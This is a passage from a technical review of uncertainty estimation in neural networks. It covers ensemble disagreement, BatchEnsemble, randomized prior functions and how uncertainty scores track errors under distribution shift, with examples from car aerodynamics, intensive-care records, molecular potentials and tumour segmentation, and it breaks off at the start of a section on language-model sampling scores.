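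They attribute this 4.2-point gain mainly to regions where softmax is overconfident, although part of it comes from ambiguous familiar images. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, meaning that familiar and unfamiliar images produce the same features, so no score computed from those features can separate them. The split depends on a good density estimate, because any error in the estimate counts as overlap. They tested only unrelated image collections with little ambiguity, and telling these apart is easier than recognizing a rare variant of a familiar disease.

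Experiments by Hein and colleagues support part of this objection. The average confidence of their network for ten-class photographs was 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on unscaled noise. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images but stayed far above the 10% that would indicate complete ignorance. Confident errors can also occur with valid pixel values. When they clipped the magnified noise to the valid range, over 98% of the images still had a confidence above 95% on every collection. The theorems therefore do not predict how confident a network will be about an unfamiliar photograph, and they do not apply to gaps between clusters of data, where the logits need not be large.

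They are more relevant to inputs with no natural upper limit, such as time. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and its date. The scan stays within the usual range while the date keeps increasing. Hoffmann and Klein show that Hein and colleagues' argument still holds, because the fixed inputs only add a constant to each unit in the first layer. The condition on V then has to hold only for the date, which means that no two classes may have logits that change with the date at the same rate.

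Hoffmann and Klein trained on data from 2005 to 2008, so a scan from 2025 lies 17 years beyond their data. They report that a network can reach its limiting confidence only a few years past its training data. Placing a Gaussian over the last layer's weights substantially improved their long-term predictions, although the later test sets contained only 92 and 11 observations.

Data entry mistakes can also produce extreme inputs. If a clerk enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms, one feature becomes 1,000 times too large, which is close to the case that Ulmer and Cinà analysed. A range check on each feature would catch this error more reliably than entropy or disagreement, but it would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

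## When do the members of an ensemble agree on inputs they have not learned?

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they process the training examples. Training makes their predictions similar where there are examples, because all the members are fitted to the same outcomes. Elsewhere, the training objective rewards neither agreement nor disagreement, so any disagreement is a by-product of training.

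Suppose an insurer predicts repair costs with an ensemble whose members each compute a weighted sum of features. One feature is 1 for electric cars and 0 for all others, and the training data contain no electric cars. The weight of that feature never affects a training prediction, so it keeps its random starting value in each member. If costs are measured in hundreds of euros and the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the members' estimates of the extra cost of an electric car vary by about 10 euros, even if the true extra cost is 2,000 euros. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero. The weight would then end up at zero in every member, and all of them would predict that electric cars cost no more to repair than other cars.

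A neural network's starting weights influence the whole function, and ensemble members usually disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found this for ensembles trained on two standard image collections. Several things can still make the members agree on such inputs.

### Drifting towards the same guess

A network that ignored its input would minimize squared error by always predicting the average outcome in the training data. A classifier that ignored its input would do best to always predict the share of each class. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that network outputs often drift towards this constant prediction as inputs become less familiar.

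They trained image and text models on eight data sets and tested them on shifted inputs such as blurred faces, sketches of objects and skin images from another country. To measure how unfamiliar the shifted inputs were, they trained a simple classifier to tell those inputs from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the predictions generally were to the constant. In the product review data set, they kept only the shifted reviews that the model got wrong, which may have exaggerated the trend there.

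Kang and colleagues explain the drift by arguing, as Pearce and colleagues also did, that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker features. These inputs only partly match the feature combinations common in training, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues removed the signal at a late layer, the biases alone gave outputs close to the best constant prediction.

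Ensemble members are trained on the same data, so they have the same best constant prediction. If their predictions all move towards it on inputs they have not learned, their disagreement falls while the entropy rises. This is an inference from the results of Kang and colleagues, who did not measure ensemble disagreement.

| Input | Probability of class 1, by member | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
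|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.55 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Ranking inputs by entropy would put the unfamiliar one first for review, while ranking them by mutual information would put it last.

For numerical predictions, the risk is greatest if the members output only a mean. They would all approach the training average, so the variance of their means would approach zero. Networks that also output a noise variance have some protection. In most of the tests by Kang and colleagues, the noise variance grew as inputs shifted further from the training data, because the best constant prediction includes the full spread of the training outcomes.

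Low entropy is weak evidence that a prediction is reliable if one class is much more common than the other. If 2% of the patients in the training data are ill, the best constant prediction is a 2% probability of illness, which has an entropy of only 0.14 bits. A network that made this prediction for every patient, whatever the scan showed, would therefore appear confident that each patient was healthy.

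Kang and colleagues also used the drift to make a model abstain when its inputs were unfamiliar. Their network predicted the reward for each action, which was 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. This is lower than the reward for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards the average rewards will abstain. On four image data sets, the network abstained more often as the shift grew, while a standard classifier almost never abstained.

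The drift does not always occur. A digit classifier's predictions moved further from the constant on images altered to fool it. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated age. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Other networks trained on the same faces could easily make the same mistake.

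### When every member learns the same cue

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in later use. The members of an ensemble may all learn the same shortcut and then agree on the wrong answer. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, found that shortcuts can also make the members disagree.

One study sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and coloured the training images red, green or blue by class. Ensembles of three small networks were trained on these images and then classified uncoloured zeros, which were not in the training data. When at least 95% of the training images had the colour cue, the members tended to choose different classes with almost complete confidence, so the mutual information was close to its maximum. Ensembles trained on plain digits disagreed far less consistently, although they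 had not seen zeros either.

The networks relied on colour. When trained only on coloured images, they classified 41% of uncoloured digits from the familiar classes correctly, compared with 97% when trained on uncoloured digits. This reliance probably explains the disagreement, because training had determined how each member handled red, green and blue digits but not uncoloured ones.

The result might be very different if the new input contained the misleading cue. Given a red 7, every member would probably choose the class for 1–3 with high confidence. The tests did not include such images, but Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that members may all learn the same shortcut and so not disagree. In a variant where the cue was a single coloured pixel, they also saw agreement rise again in the later stages of training when every training image had the pixel.

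When disagreement is used for triage, it may therefore reveal a shortcut if the cue is missing, but not if the cue is present, such as a clinician's measurement mark on a malignant skin lesion.

### Cheaper ensembles

Several methods try to get the benefits of an ensemble without training several full networks. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix W in each layer, and each member has two short lists of numbers, r and s. Its weight in row i and column j is

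Wᵢⱼ rᵢ sⱼ

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an extra member adds 2,000 parameters instead of a million. But each member can only rescale the rows and columns of the same weight matrix, which limits how much the members can differ.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs in ten classes and tested them on heavily corrupted photographs and on house numbers. The table shows the average mutual information between members and, in the last column, the AUROC for telling house numbers from familiar photographs.

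| Method | Familiar photographs | Corrupted photographs | House numbers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | – | – | 0.893 |
| MC dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed even on house numbers, and its AUROC was about the same as a single network's. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, its members had almost identical weights and nearly always chose the same class. BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results, using larger networks and longer training than Zamyatin and colleagues did.

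The method also did better in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on tabular data and time series. Its uncertainty estimates were about as good overall as those of deep ensembles. In one test, on California house prices, the researchers kept homes with extreme values of two features out of the training data. The epistemic variance rose from 0.001 on the ordinary test data to 0.073 on the shifted data for BatchEnsemble, and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble.

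In this case, BatchEnsemble's variance increased less but was closer to the actual error. Both methods had a root-mean-square error of about 0.18 on the shifted data, which corresponds to an average squared error of about 0.03. The deep ensemble's variance was more than ten times too large. These averages do not measure how well each method's variance ranked the individual homes.

Another way to save computation is to attach many output layers to one shared network. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, trained 100-member ensembles this way. In some runs, the members became more alike as training continued, until the variance between them was almost zero. Even a large ensemble can therefore show too little disagreement to be useful.

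Researchers in medical imaging often reuse the models from cross-validation, a procedure for estimating accuracy, as an ensemble. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the data into five parts and train five models, leaving out a different part each time. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 studies that used ensembles to estimate uncertainty when outlining organs or tumours. Seven of the studies called a set of cross-validation models a deep ensemble, although the members of a deep ensemble all train on the full data set.

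These cross-validation models do not necessarily disagree less. Any two of them share only three quarters of their training examples, so they can disagree because their data differ as well as their random starts. If the data contain one example of a rare condition, four models train on it and the fifth does not. Their disagreement could be a useful sign that examples are scarce, but it does not show how uncertain a model trained on all the data would be.

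Kirscher and colleagues compared the two kinds of ensemble on MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the eye, with five networks in each ensemble. Both kinds produced about equally accurate outlines. The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three data sets. On the MRI scans, for example, their average calibration error was 0.167, compared with 0.193 for the other kind. They also ranked cases slightly better for review (an AURC of 0.044 compared with 0.046 on the CT scans), but the differences were not statistically significant. On shifted data, neither kind was consistently better. The mislabelling therefore seems to matter less for triage than for interpreting the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

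### Larger members may differ less

Disagreement can also shrink because the individual members improve. Suppose each member is itself the average of M independently trained networks. If the predictions of single networks have variance v, the members' predictions have variance v/M. With v = 1 and M = 16, that is about 0.06. The variance falls this way for every input, including those far from any training data, but any error the networks share remains.

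Kirsch (2024) demonstrated this in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* with 24 networks trained on photographs. Kirsch first treated each network as a separate member, then combined them into fewer, larger members, ending with two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on images of house numbers fell, and this score became slightly worse at distinguishing those images from familiar photographs.

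Kirsch suggests that a wide network may also behave like an average of many smaller ones. To look for signs of this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, making their hidden layers up to 128 times wider, and tested them on images of clothing.

| Width of layers | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC for clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
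| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Accuracy on the digits stayed between 98% and 99%. Mutual information fell by half on clothing and by about three quarters on digits, so the score became slightly better at separating the two. A team that reviews the tenth of cases with the highest scores would lose nothing here by using wider networks. But if it kept a threshold chosen for the narrow networks, it could accept many more of the clothing images.

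The improvement in ranking may not hold for harder problems. Kirsch cites a 2024 preprint by Fellaji and Pennerath, in which similar ensembles trained on photographs became significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

To test the hidden-ensemble explanation, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide digit classifier by switching off different parts of it. These networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones. The result fits the explanation but does not prove it, especially since the procedure was designed to select parts that differed as much as possible. Kirsch says other explanations remain possible.

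### Could one larger network do the same job?

If a large network resembles an ensemble, it might also replace one. Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement provides information about unfamiliar images that a single network cannot. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the probability of class k. The uncertainty of the ensemble's averaged prediction is then

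average uncertainty of the members + variance of their probabilities

where the variance is summed over the classes. With two classes and members at 0.9 and 0.7, the average uncertainty is 0.30 and the variance is 0.02, which gives 0.32 for the averaged prediction.

Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed about as much on shifted images as on familiar ones after adjusting for how uncertain the individual predictions were, which suggests that disagreement is not a separate sign of unfamiliarity. They tested ten ensembles trained on small photographs and three trained on ImageNet, and the differences were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Disagreement was higher overall on the shifted images because more of them made the individual members uncertain. Exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, did give higher variance on unfamiliar inputs after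 a similar adjustment.

They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network whose predicted probabilities had the same average squared error. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. By the Krogh–Vedelsby identity, disagreement equals the gain from averaging the members, so disagreement seems largely to identify images on which a wider network would also do better.

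These results apply to image classifiers, and the shifted images still belonged to the training classes. The images came from other collections or had added blur, fog or similar effects. The results therefore provide little evidence about regions with no training examples, such as a new class.

The practical case for ensembles is still strong. Abe and colleagues themselves consider ensembling a reliable way to improve an existing network, because training one larger network to the same standard is not always easy. Zamyatin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that, for the same total number of weights, enlarging a network and ensembling it have different advantages. Their own deep ensemble detected house numbers better than a single network, but that network was the size of one member, so the comparison does not show whether a larger single network would have done as well.

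Users who want to separate ignorance from noise still need several predictions. Abe and colleagues advise caution here too, because they found that ensemble disagreement depended closely on the individual members' uncertainty, which is supposed to represent noise.

### Adding a fixed random function to each member

Instead of relying on training to leave differences between members, engineers can build them in. Osband and colleagues do this with randomized prior functions. The prediction of member m is the sum of two parts:

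fₘ(x) + pₘ(x)

The function pₘ is random and stays fixed. It can be, for example, an untrained network with random weights. Training adjusts only fₘ, so that their sum matches the data. Each member also trains on a slightly different version of the data, made by adding random noise to the outcomes or resampling the examples. At the training points, fₘ has to compensate for pₘ, so the members roughly agree. Elsewhere, fₘ does not have to compensate, so the members can disagree.

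Osband and colleagues developed the method for systems that learn by trial and error. If such a system has never received a reward, the members of an ordinary ensemble may all learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in situations it has never tried. Their agreement gives the system no reason to explore. Adding a different random function to each member makes the members likely to disagree about those situations.

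For linear models with normally distributed noise, they proved that the method produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. The simplest case is an unknown mean with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1. Each member draws a number p from the prior, adds its own noise to each of the n observations to get ỹᵢ, and chooses w to minimize

Σ (ỹᵢ − p − w)² + w²

The solution gives a prediction of

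p + w = (p + Σ ỹᵢ) / (n + 1)

Across members, p and each of the n noise terms have a variance of 1. The variance of the prediction is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1), which equals the posterior variance. Unlike the spread of dropout in the example of copied data, this variance shrinks as observations accumulate.

In the insurance example, each member's fixed function could include a random extra cost for electric cars, drawn with a standard deviation of 2,000 euros. Weight decay would still shrink the trained weight to zero, but the random cost would remain, so the members would now disagree strongly about electric cars.

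No such proof exists for neural networks. A network that learns to compensate for the random function at the training points may also learn to compensate for it elsewhere, and the disagreement would shrink again. The method also cannot reveal errors in the training data, such as those from a thermometer that always reads too high.

The size of the disagreement also depends on the random functions. If their standard deviation were 10 euros instead of 2,000, the members would again almost agree about electric cars. They would agree completely if the random functions ignored whether a car is electric. The insurer cannot use its training data to choose the right standard deviation, because none of its claims involve an electric car.

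## When errors grow under distribution shift, how much does uncertainty grow?

Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, usually makes predictions worse. Triage can still work if the uncertainty scores rise with the errors, because more cases exceed the review threshold. But suppose a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% on sharp photographs to 70% on blurred ones, while its average confidence falls only from 95% to 85%. With a threshold chosen on the sharp photographs, far more errors will go unreviewed than the user planned.

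In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They trained classifiers on photographs, newsgroup posts and records of clicks on online ads, then tested them on altered data. They altered the photographs with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, over the resulting 80 versions of two photograph collections. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile.

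| Method | Ten classes, median | Ten classes, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both declined with every method as the corruption became stronger. Ensembles held up best on most data sets, and their lead was clearest under strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the filters in a single network did not improve its results under medium or strong corruption, so size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and under mild shifts but much less well under strong ones. On the advertising data, where the shift replaced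 some entries with random ones, temperature scaling made the probabilities slightly worse.

This benchmark is only indirect evidence that uncertainty scores fail where training data are sparse, though later work often cites it for that claim. Ovadia and colleagues averaged calibration over whole corrupted test sets and did not measure how many training examples lay near each test input. A blurred photograph of a dog still belongs to a class the network has learned. Poor calibration on such photographs could come from a lack of similar training examples or from the loss of details the network relied on.

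Their tests on inputs from classes absent from training are more relevant to this question. Most methods gave confident, low-entropy predictions when a digit classifier received images of letters. In another test, they trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria and added sequences from 60 unknown classes at test time. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. These tests show that uncertainty scores can stay low on new classes, but they do not relate the scores to the local density of training data either.

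### Comparing the two rises

Tangsali and colleagues compare the growth of uncertainty with the growth of error directly. They define a growth ratio:

growth ratio = (uncertainty on shifted cases / uncertainty on familiar cases) ÷ (error on shifted cases / error on familiar cases)

A ratio of 1 means that the error and the uncertainty grew by the same factor. If the error grows and the ratio is below 1, the uncertainty has not grown in proportion.

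The car-aerodynamics models were trained on 3,252 Fastback shapes and tested on 100 new Fastbacks, 100 Notchbacks and 100 Estatebacks. A Notchback's rear is fairly similar to a Fastback's, while an Estateback's is much blunter. The table gives growth factors for surface pressure relative to Fastbacks. The last column shows how well the average uncertainty over all predicted quantities separated the unfamiliar shapes from Fastbacks.

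| Method | Shape | Uncertainty | Error | Growth ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Notchback | 1.007 | 1.037 | 0.971 | 0.562 |
| MC dropout | Notchback | 0.988 | 1.049 | 0.941 | 0.451 |
| Gaussian process method | Notchback | 1.001 | 1.045 | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Deep ensemble | Estateback | 1.108 | 1.346 | 0.823 | 0.883 |
| MC dropout | Estateback | 1.029 | 1.183 | 0.869 | 0.650 |
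| Gaussian process method | Estateback | 1.039 | 1.235 | 0.841 | 0.719 |

The ensemble has the lowest growth ratio on Estatebacks but is by far the best at detecting them. The ratio can be low even when detection is good, because it also depends on how much the predictions deteriorate. With dropout's errors, an uninformative score that was the same for every car would have a ratio of 1/1.183, or 0.85, and dropout's actual ratio is barely higher at 0.869. With the ensemble's errors, the uninformative score would have a ratio of only 0.74, compared with the ensemble's actual 0.823.

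The ensemble's uncertainty rose by 10.8% and its error by 34.6%, so its uncertainty rose about a third as much as its error. For the other two methods, uncertainty rose about a sixth as much as error. An increase of 10.8% can still produce an AUROC of 0.883, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If Fastbacks all have similar scores, a small increase puts most Estatebacks above them.

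### Why rescaling does not help

Multiplying the scores by a constant fitted on held-out familiar data cannot change the growth ratio. If the constant is s, the first fraction becomes

(s × uncertainty on shifted cases) / (s × uncertainty on familiar cases)

and s cancels out.

Suppose rescaling makes the ensemble's typical pressure error and its uncertainty both equal to 10 units on Fastbacks. On Estatebacks the error is then 13.46 and the uncertainty 11.08, so the error is 21% larger than the uncertainty. Multiplying all the scores by a further 1.21 would correct this on Estatebacks but make the uncertainty 21% too large on Fastbacks.

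A formula that stretches high scores more than low ones could change the ratio. Raising the ensemble's scores to the power of about 2.9 would make their rise on Estatebacks roughly match the rise in error, because 1.108 to that power is about 1.35. But dropout would need a power of about 5.9, and calculating either power requires knowing the errors on Estatebacks.

How much this matters depends on the quantity being predicted. After rescaling on a separate set of Fastbacks, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 95.4% of the true values on the test Fastbacks and 94.7% on Estatebacks, both close to the intended 95%. These figures average over pressure and three components of the friction on the car's surface, and the ensemble's friction errors grew by only 5% to 13%. For the Gaussian process method, the share of true values inside the intervals fell from 94.9% to 91.1%.

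The consequences were worse for aeroplane wings. Tangsali and colleagues trained models on air flow around wing sections at angles between about −2.5 and 12.5 degrees, then tested them up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end. They did not test an ensemble here. The growth ratio was 0.768 for dropout and about 0.70 for the Gaussian process method. After rescaling on familiar angles, errors at unfamiliar angles were 2.0 times the stated uncertainty for dropout and 4.7 times for the Gaussian process method, by the root-mean-square measure.

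Dropout looks better in this comparison partly because its predictions were already poor at familiar angles. Its average relative error rose from 0.181 at those angles to 0.191 at unfamiliar ones, while the Gaussian process method's rose from 0.085 to 0.150. The Gaussian process method was still more accurate on average at both. Its lower ratio may be surprising for a Gaussian process, but this one measures distance between features that the network has learned. A later section discusses how that can go wrong.

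### Small shifts are harder to notice

None of the methods could reliably distinguish Notchbacks from Fastbacks. The AUROCs ranged from 0.451 to 0.562, and all the confidence intervals included 0.5. Dropout's uncertainty even fell slightly. The failure did little harm here because pressure errors rose by only 4% to 5%. But a shift that barely changes the scores can be far more harmful, as earlier tests on hospital records showed.

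In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of their stay. They left one clinically defined group out of training at a time, such as patients with epilepsy or emergency admissions, and checked whether that group received higher uncertainty scores than patients like those in the training data. They compared plain networks, MC dropout, several kinds of ensemble and other methods on two large American databases. Almost all the methods did poorly on this test for almost every group.

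The exception was newborns, for whom the scores did give a warning. Newborns differed significantly from the training patients on 70% of the features, more than any other group in that database, and the networks could not predict their deaths, with AUROCs of 0.52 or lower.

Most of the models predicted deaths among emergency admissions with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75, compared with about 0.85 for ordinary test patients, yet their uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying the emergency group. Emergencies made up 87% of admissions, so excluding them from training also left much less data. This may account for some of the drop in accuracy, but the low uncertainty is still a problem.

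Uncertainty scores can also miss a shift that does no damage. When Ulmer and colleagues trained networks on one database and tested them on the other, most scores did not reliably flag the new patients, but most networks still predicted deaths with an AUROC of about 0.87. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have sent all of these patients for review, with little benefit.

A larger shift is easier to detect only if the scores respond to that kind of change. Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one randomly chosen feature at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. As the factor grew, most methods became worse at detecting the corrupted records, until they did far worse than chance. This is the saturation described in an earlier section. A method that detects a moderate shift may therefore miss an extreme one.

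Molecular models provide a more encouraging case. In *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, Kellner and Ceriotti (2024) trained a shallow ensemble, whose members share all but the last layer of the network, on 20,000 small organic molecules to predict the energy needed to form them. They then tested it on about 3,000 "inconsistent" structures, whose bonds differed from the intended ones after a computer optimized their shapes, and some of which had broken into fragments.

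Kellner and Ceriotti called an error large if it was more than three times the average error on familiar molecules, and checked whether the predicted error was on the same side of that threshold.

| Structures | Classified correctly | Large errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar molecules | 96% | – |
| All inconsistent structures | 72% | 26% |
| Those that broke into fragments | 80% | 11% |

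The percentages are shares of all the structures in each row, so the ensemble must have missed more than 26% of the inconsistent structures that had large errors. The more extreme structures were easier to flag, which is consistent with the results for Estatebacks and newborns.

The same kind of ensemble was tested on the surface of liquid water after training only on water without a surface. Its uncertainty was clearly higher for the surface structures than for ordinary room-temperature water, although it underestimated the errors. Adding 25 surface structures to the training data substantially improved both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates. The original scores would still have helped a team decide which structures to simulate next.

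### When uncertainty levels off

In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty behaved less usefully in carbon crystals. They built four ensembles of 100 models each. One used different random starts, one resampled the training data, one used dropout, and one saved the same network at different stages of training. They trained the models on data covering graphene, graphite and diamond, then stretched and compressed perfect crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical calculations.

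For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near the natural spacing of the atoms. Under strong stretching or compression the errors grew, but in many cases the uncertainty grew too slowly, levelled off or even shrank. The results were worse for diamond, whose predicted energy flattened out under stretching when it should have risen, while the uncertainty stayed low. Most of the true values lay more than one standard deviation from the prediction, compared with the roughly one third expected under good calibration.

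This happened even though the training set contained 759 diamond structures. Those structures came from simulations of vibrating atoms at 300 to 900 kelvin, whereas the test used perfectly regular crystals at absolute zero. Kurniawan and colleagues plotted the surroundings of each atom along the two directions that captured 98% of the variation in the training data. The test structures for diamond and for strongly compressed graphene and graphite hardly overlapped with the training data. The plot is more direct evidence about sparse regions than the corrupted photographs are, because it shows where the test inputs lie relative to the training examples, which a count of diamond examples would not show.

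Errors can also grow more than uncertainty without any obvious shift. Tangsali and colleagues trained models to predict how a car body deforms in a crash, varying the thickness of 33 parts by up to 20%. The seven test designs lay within the same range, but rebound dominated the crash in two of them. The Gaussian process method's errors on those two were 3.54 times as large as on the other five, while its uncertainty was almost unchanged (0.99 times). With dropout, the error was 1.77 times as large and the uncertainty 0.89 times. By the definition above, the growth ratios would be about 0.28 and 0.50, far lower than for the unfamiliar cars. Seven designs are too few to show how often this happens, but checking the range of the inputs would not have flagged either design.

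Epistemic uncertainty sometimes rises under distribution shift, as expected. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) describes a model that forecast two clinical scores and the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in the disease. On patients from a different study, the model's epistemic uncertainty was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high as on familiar patients, while the model's estimate of the noise changed by less than 10%. Whether that increase is enough depends on how much the errors grew. A 21% increase would be ample if the errors grew by 10%, but not if they doubled.

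The same study gives a practical reason why uncertainty may rise too little. Some measurements were missing for the new patients, and the researchers filled them in with averages. This gave the new patients nearly the same values on those features and made them look less unusual than they were. If hospitals fill gaps in their records this way, the uncertainty score may not reflect the full shift.

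### A case where disagreement nearly kept pace

In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) studied networks that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. They compared the confidence of a single network with the disagreement among three networks. They degraded the scans of 271 patients with noise, blur, altered contrast and a bias field, which makes one part of an image brighter than another.

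Under the strongest bias field, the single network's overlap with the experts' outlines fell from 0.900 to 0.882. Its calibration error rose by 25%, but its uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement among the three networks rose more, by 23% under the bias field and 31% under the strongest blur.

The overlap's shortfall from perfect rose by 18%, from 0.100 before the bias field to 0.118 after it. Disagreement grew more than that, which seems to contradict the pattern of the car and wing tests, but Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance. Its square root, the standard deviation that Tangsali and colleagues used, rose by only about 11%, less than the shortfall. The comparison is rough in any case, because the overlap figures are for the single network and a shortfall in overlap is not the same kind of quantity as a pressure error. Comparing growth ratios across studies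 requires first checking whether each score is a variance or a standard deviation.

The corruptions were also mild and artificial. On unseen patients from the organizers of a tumour-outlining competition, an ensemble of five networks averaged a whole-tumour overlap of 0.875, compared with 0.925 for single networks on held-out training cases. Much of the difficulty came from small secondary tumours that the ensemble missed. A hospital would most want to know whether disagreement would have flagged those patients, but Shet and colleagues could not check this from the competition's results.

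### Does the ranking survive?

A team that can check only a fixed number of predictions can tolerate uncertainty scores that are too low, as long as the worst predictions still get the highest scores. The scores ranked errors about as well on Estatebacks as on Fastbacks. For the ensemble, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error at different points on the car was 0.55 on Fastbacks and 0.56 on Estatebacks. Tangsali and colleagues report a modest gain from using the scores to choose which whole cars to send to the slow simulator.

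A score that orders cars correctly within each group can still misorder a queue that mixes the groups. If half the cars are Fastbacks and half are Estatebacks, a score that rises too little for the Estatebacks will place some of them behind Fastbacks with smaller errors.

In the brain tumour study, the AUROC for finding wrongly labelled voxels fell only from about 0.87 to 0.86. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested a medical image model under much harsher noise and blur:

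| Shift | Overlap with experts' outlines | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 |

Relative to an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, the uncertainty score lost about 42% of its advantage over random ordering under the strong shift and slightly more under the mild one. The study concludes that uncertainty degrades less than the outlines do because the AUROC fell by only 14% while the overlap fell by 75%, but this comparison understates the score's loss by ignoring the chance level. Reviewing the most uncertain pixels also helped little under the strong shift, because most of the pixels were wrong. The study recommends flagging whole images instead once the AUROC falls below about 0.70.

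For interatomic potentials, the ranking sometimes reverses. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) trained separate, smaller models to estimate the uncertainty of two general-purpose potentials, which can be used on many materials without retraining. They left the potentials themselves unchanged. On familiar kinds of structure, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was positive in every case and reached 0.64.

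They then predicted how strongly molecules stick to surfaces, using seven unfamiliar collections. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error ranged from below zero to 0.76, depending on the collection, the potential and the uncertainty method. When the correlation is negative, reviewing the predictions with the highest uncertainty scores first tends to select the better ones, so choosing at random would work better. Calibration was also worse. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (worst possible), some methods averaged more than 0.35, whereas the best figure on familiar structures was 0.005.

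Broader training data helped. The shallow ensemble had a negative correlation on four of the seven collections when the potential and the uncertainty data were narrower in scope, but on only one when both were broader. For all the methods, the remaining failures involved medium-sized organic molecules, which are furthest from the training data. Fine-tuning on the most difficult collections made the correlations there positive too, but it requires accurate reference energies for some of the new structures, so it cannot help a chemist decide whether to trust the first prediction for an unfamiliar material.

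## Do language models show the same failures when they sample several answers?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually draws the next one at random from those probabilities. Each step is therefore a classification with its own entropy, and *token entropy* is the average of these entropies over the answer. Token entropy reflects differences in wording as well as in meaning. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", token entropy rises even though both answers mean the same thing.

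Other scores compare several answers that the model samples for the same question. *Self-consistency* is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer. *Semantic entropy* groups the samples by meaning before computing the entropy. The standard reference for it is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues, which developed an idea that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar had proposed the year before. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes the procedure: a smaller model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and if both do, they go into the same group. If p_c is the share of samples in group c,

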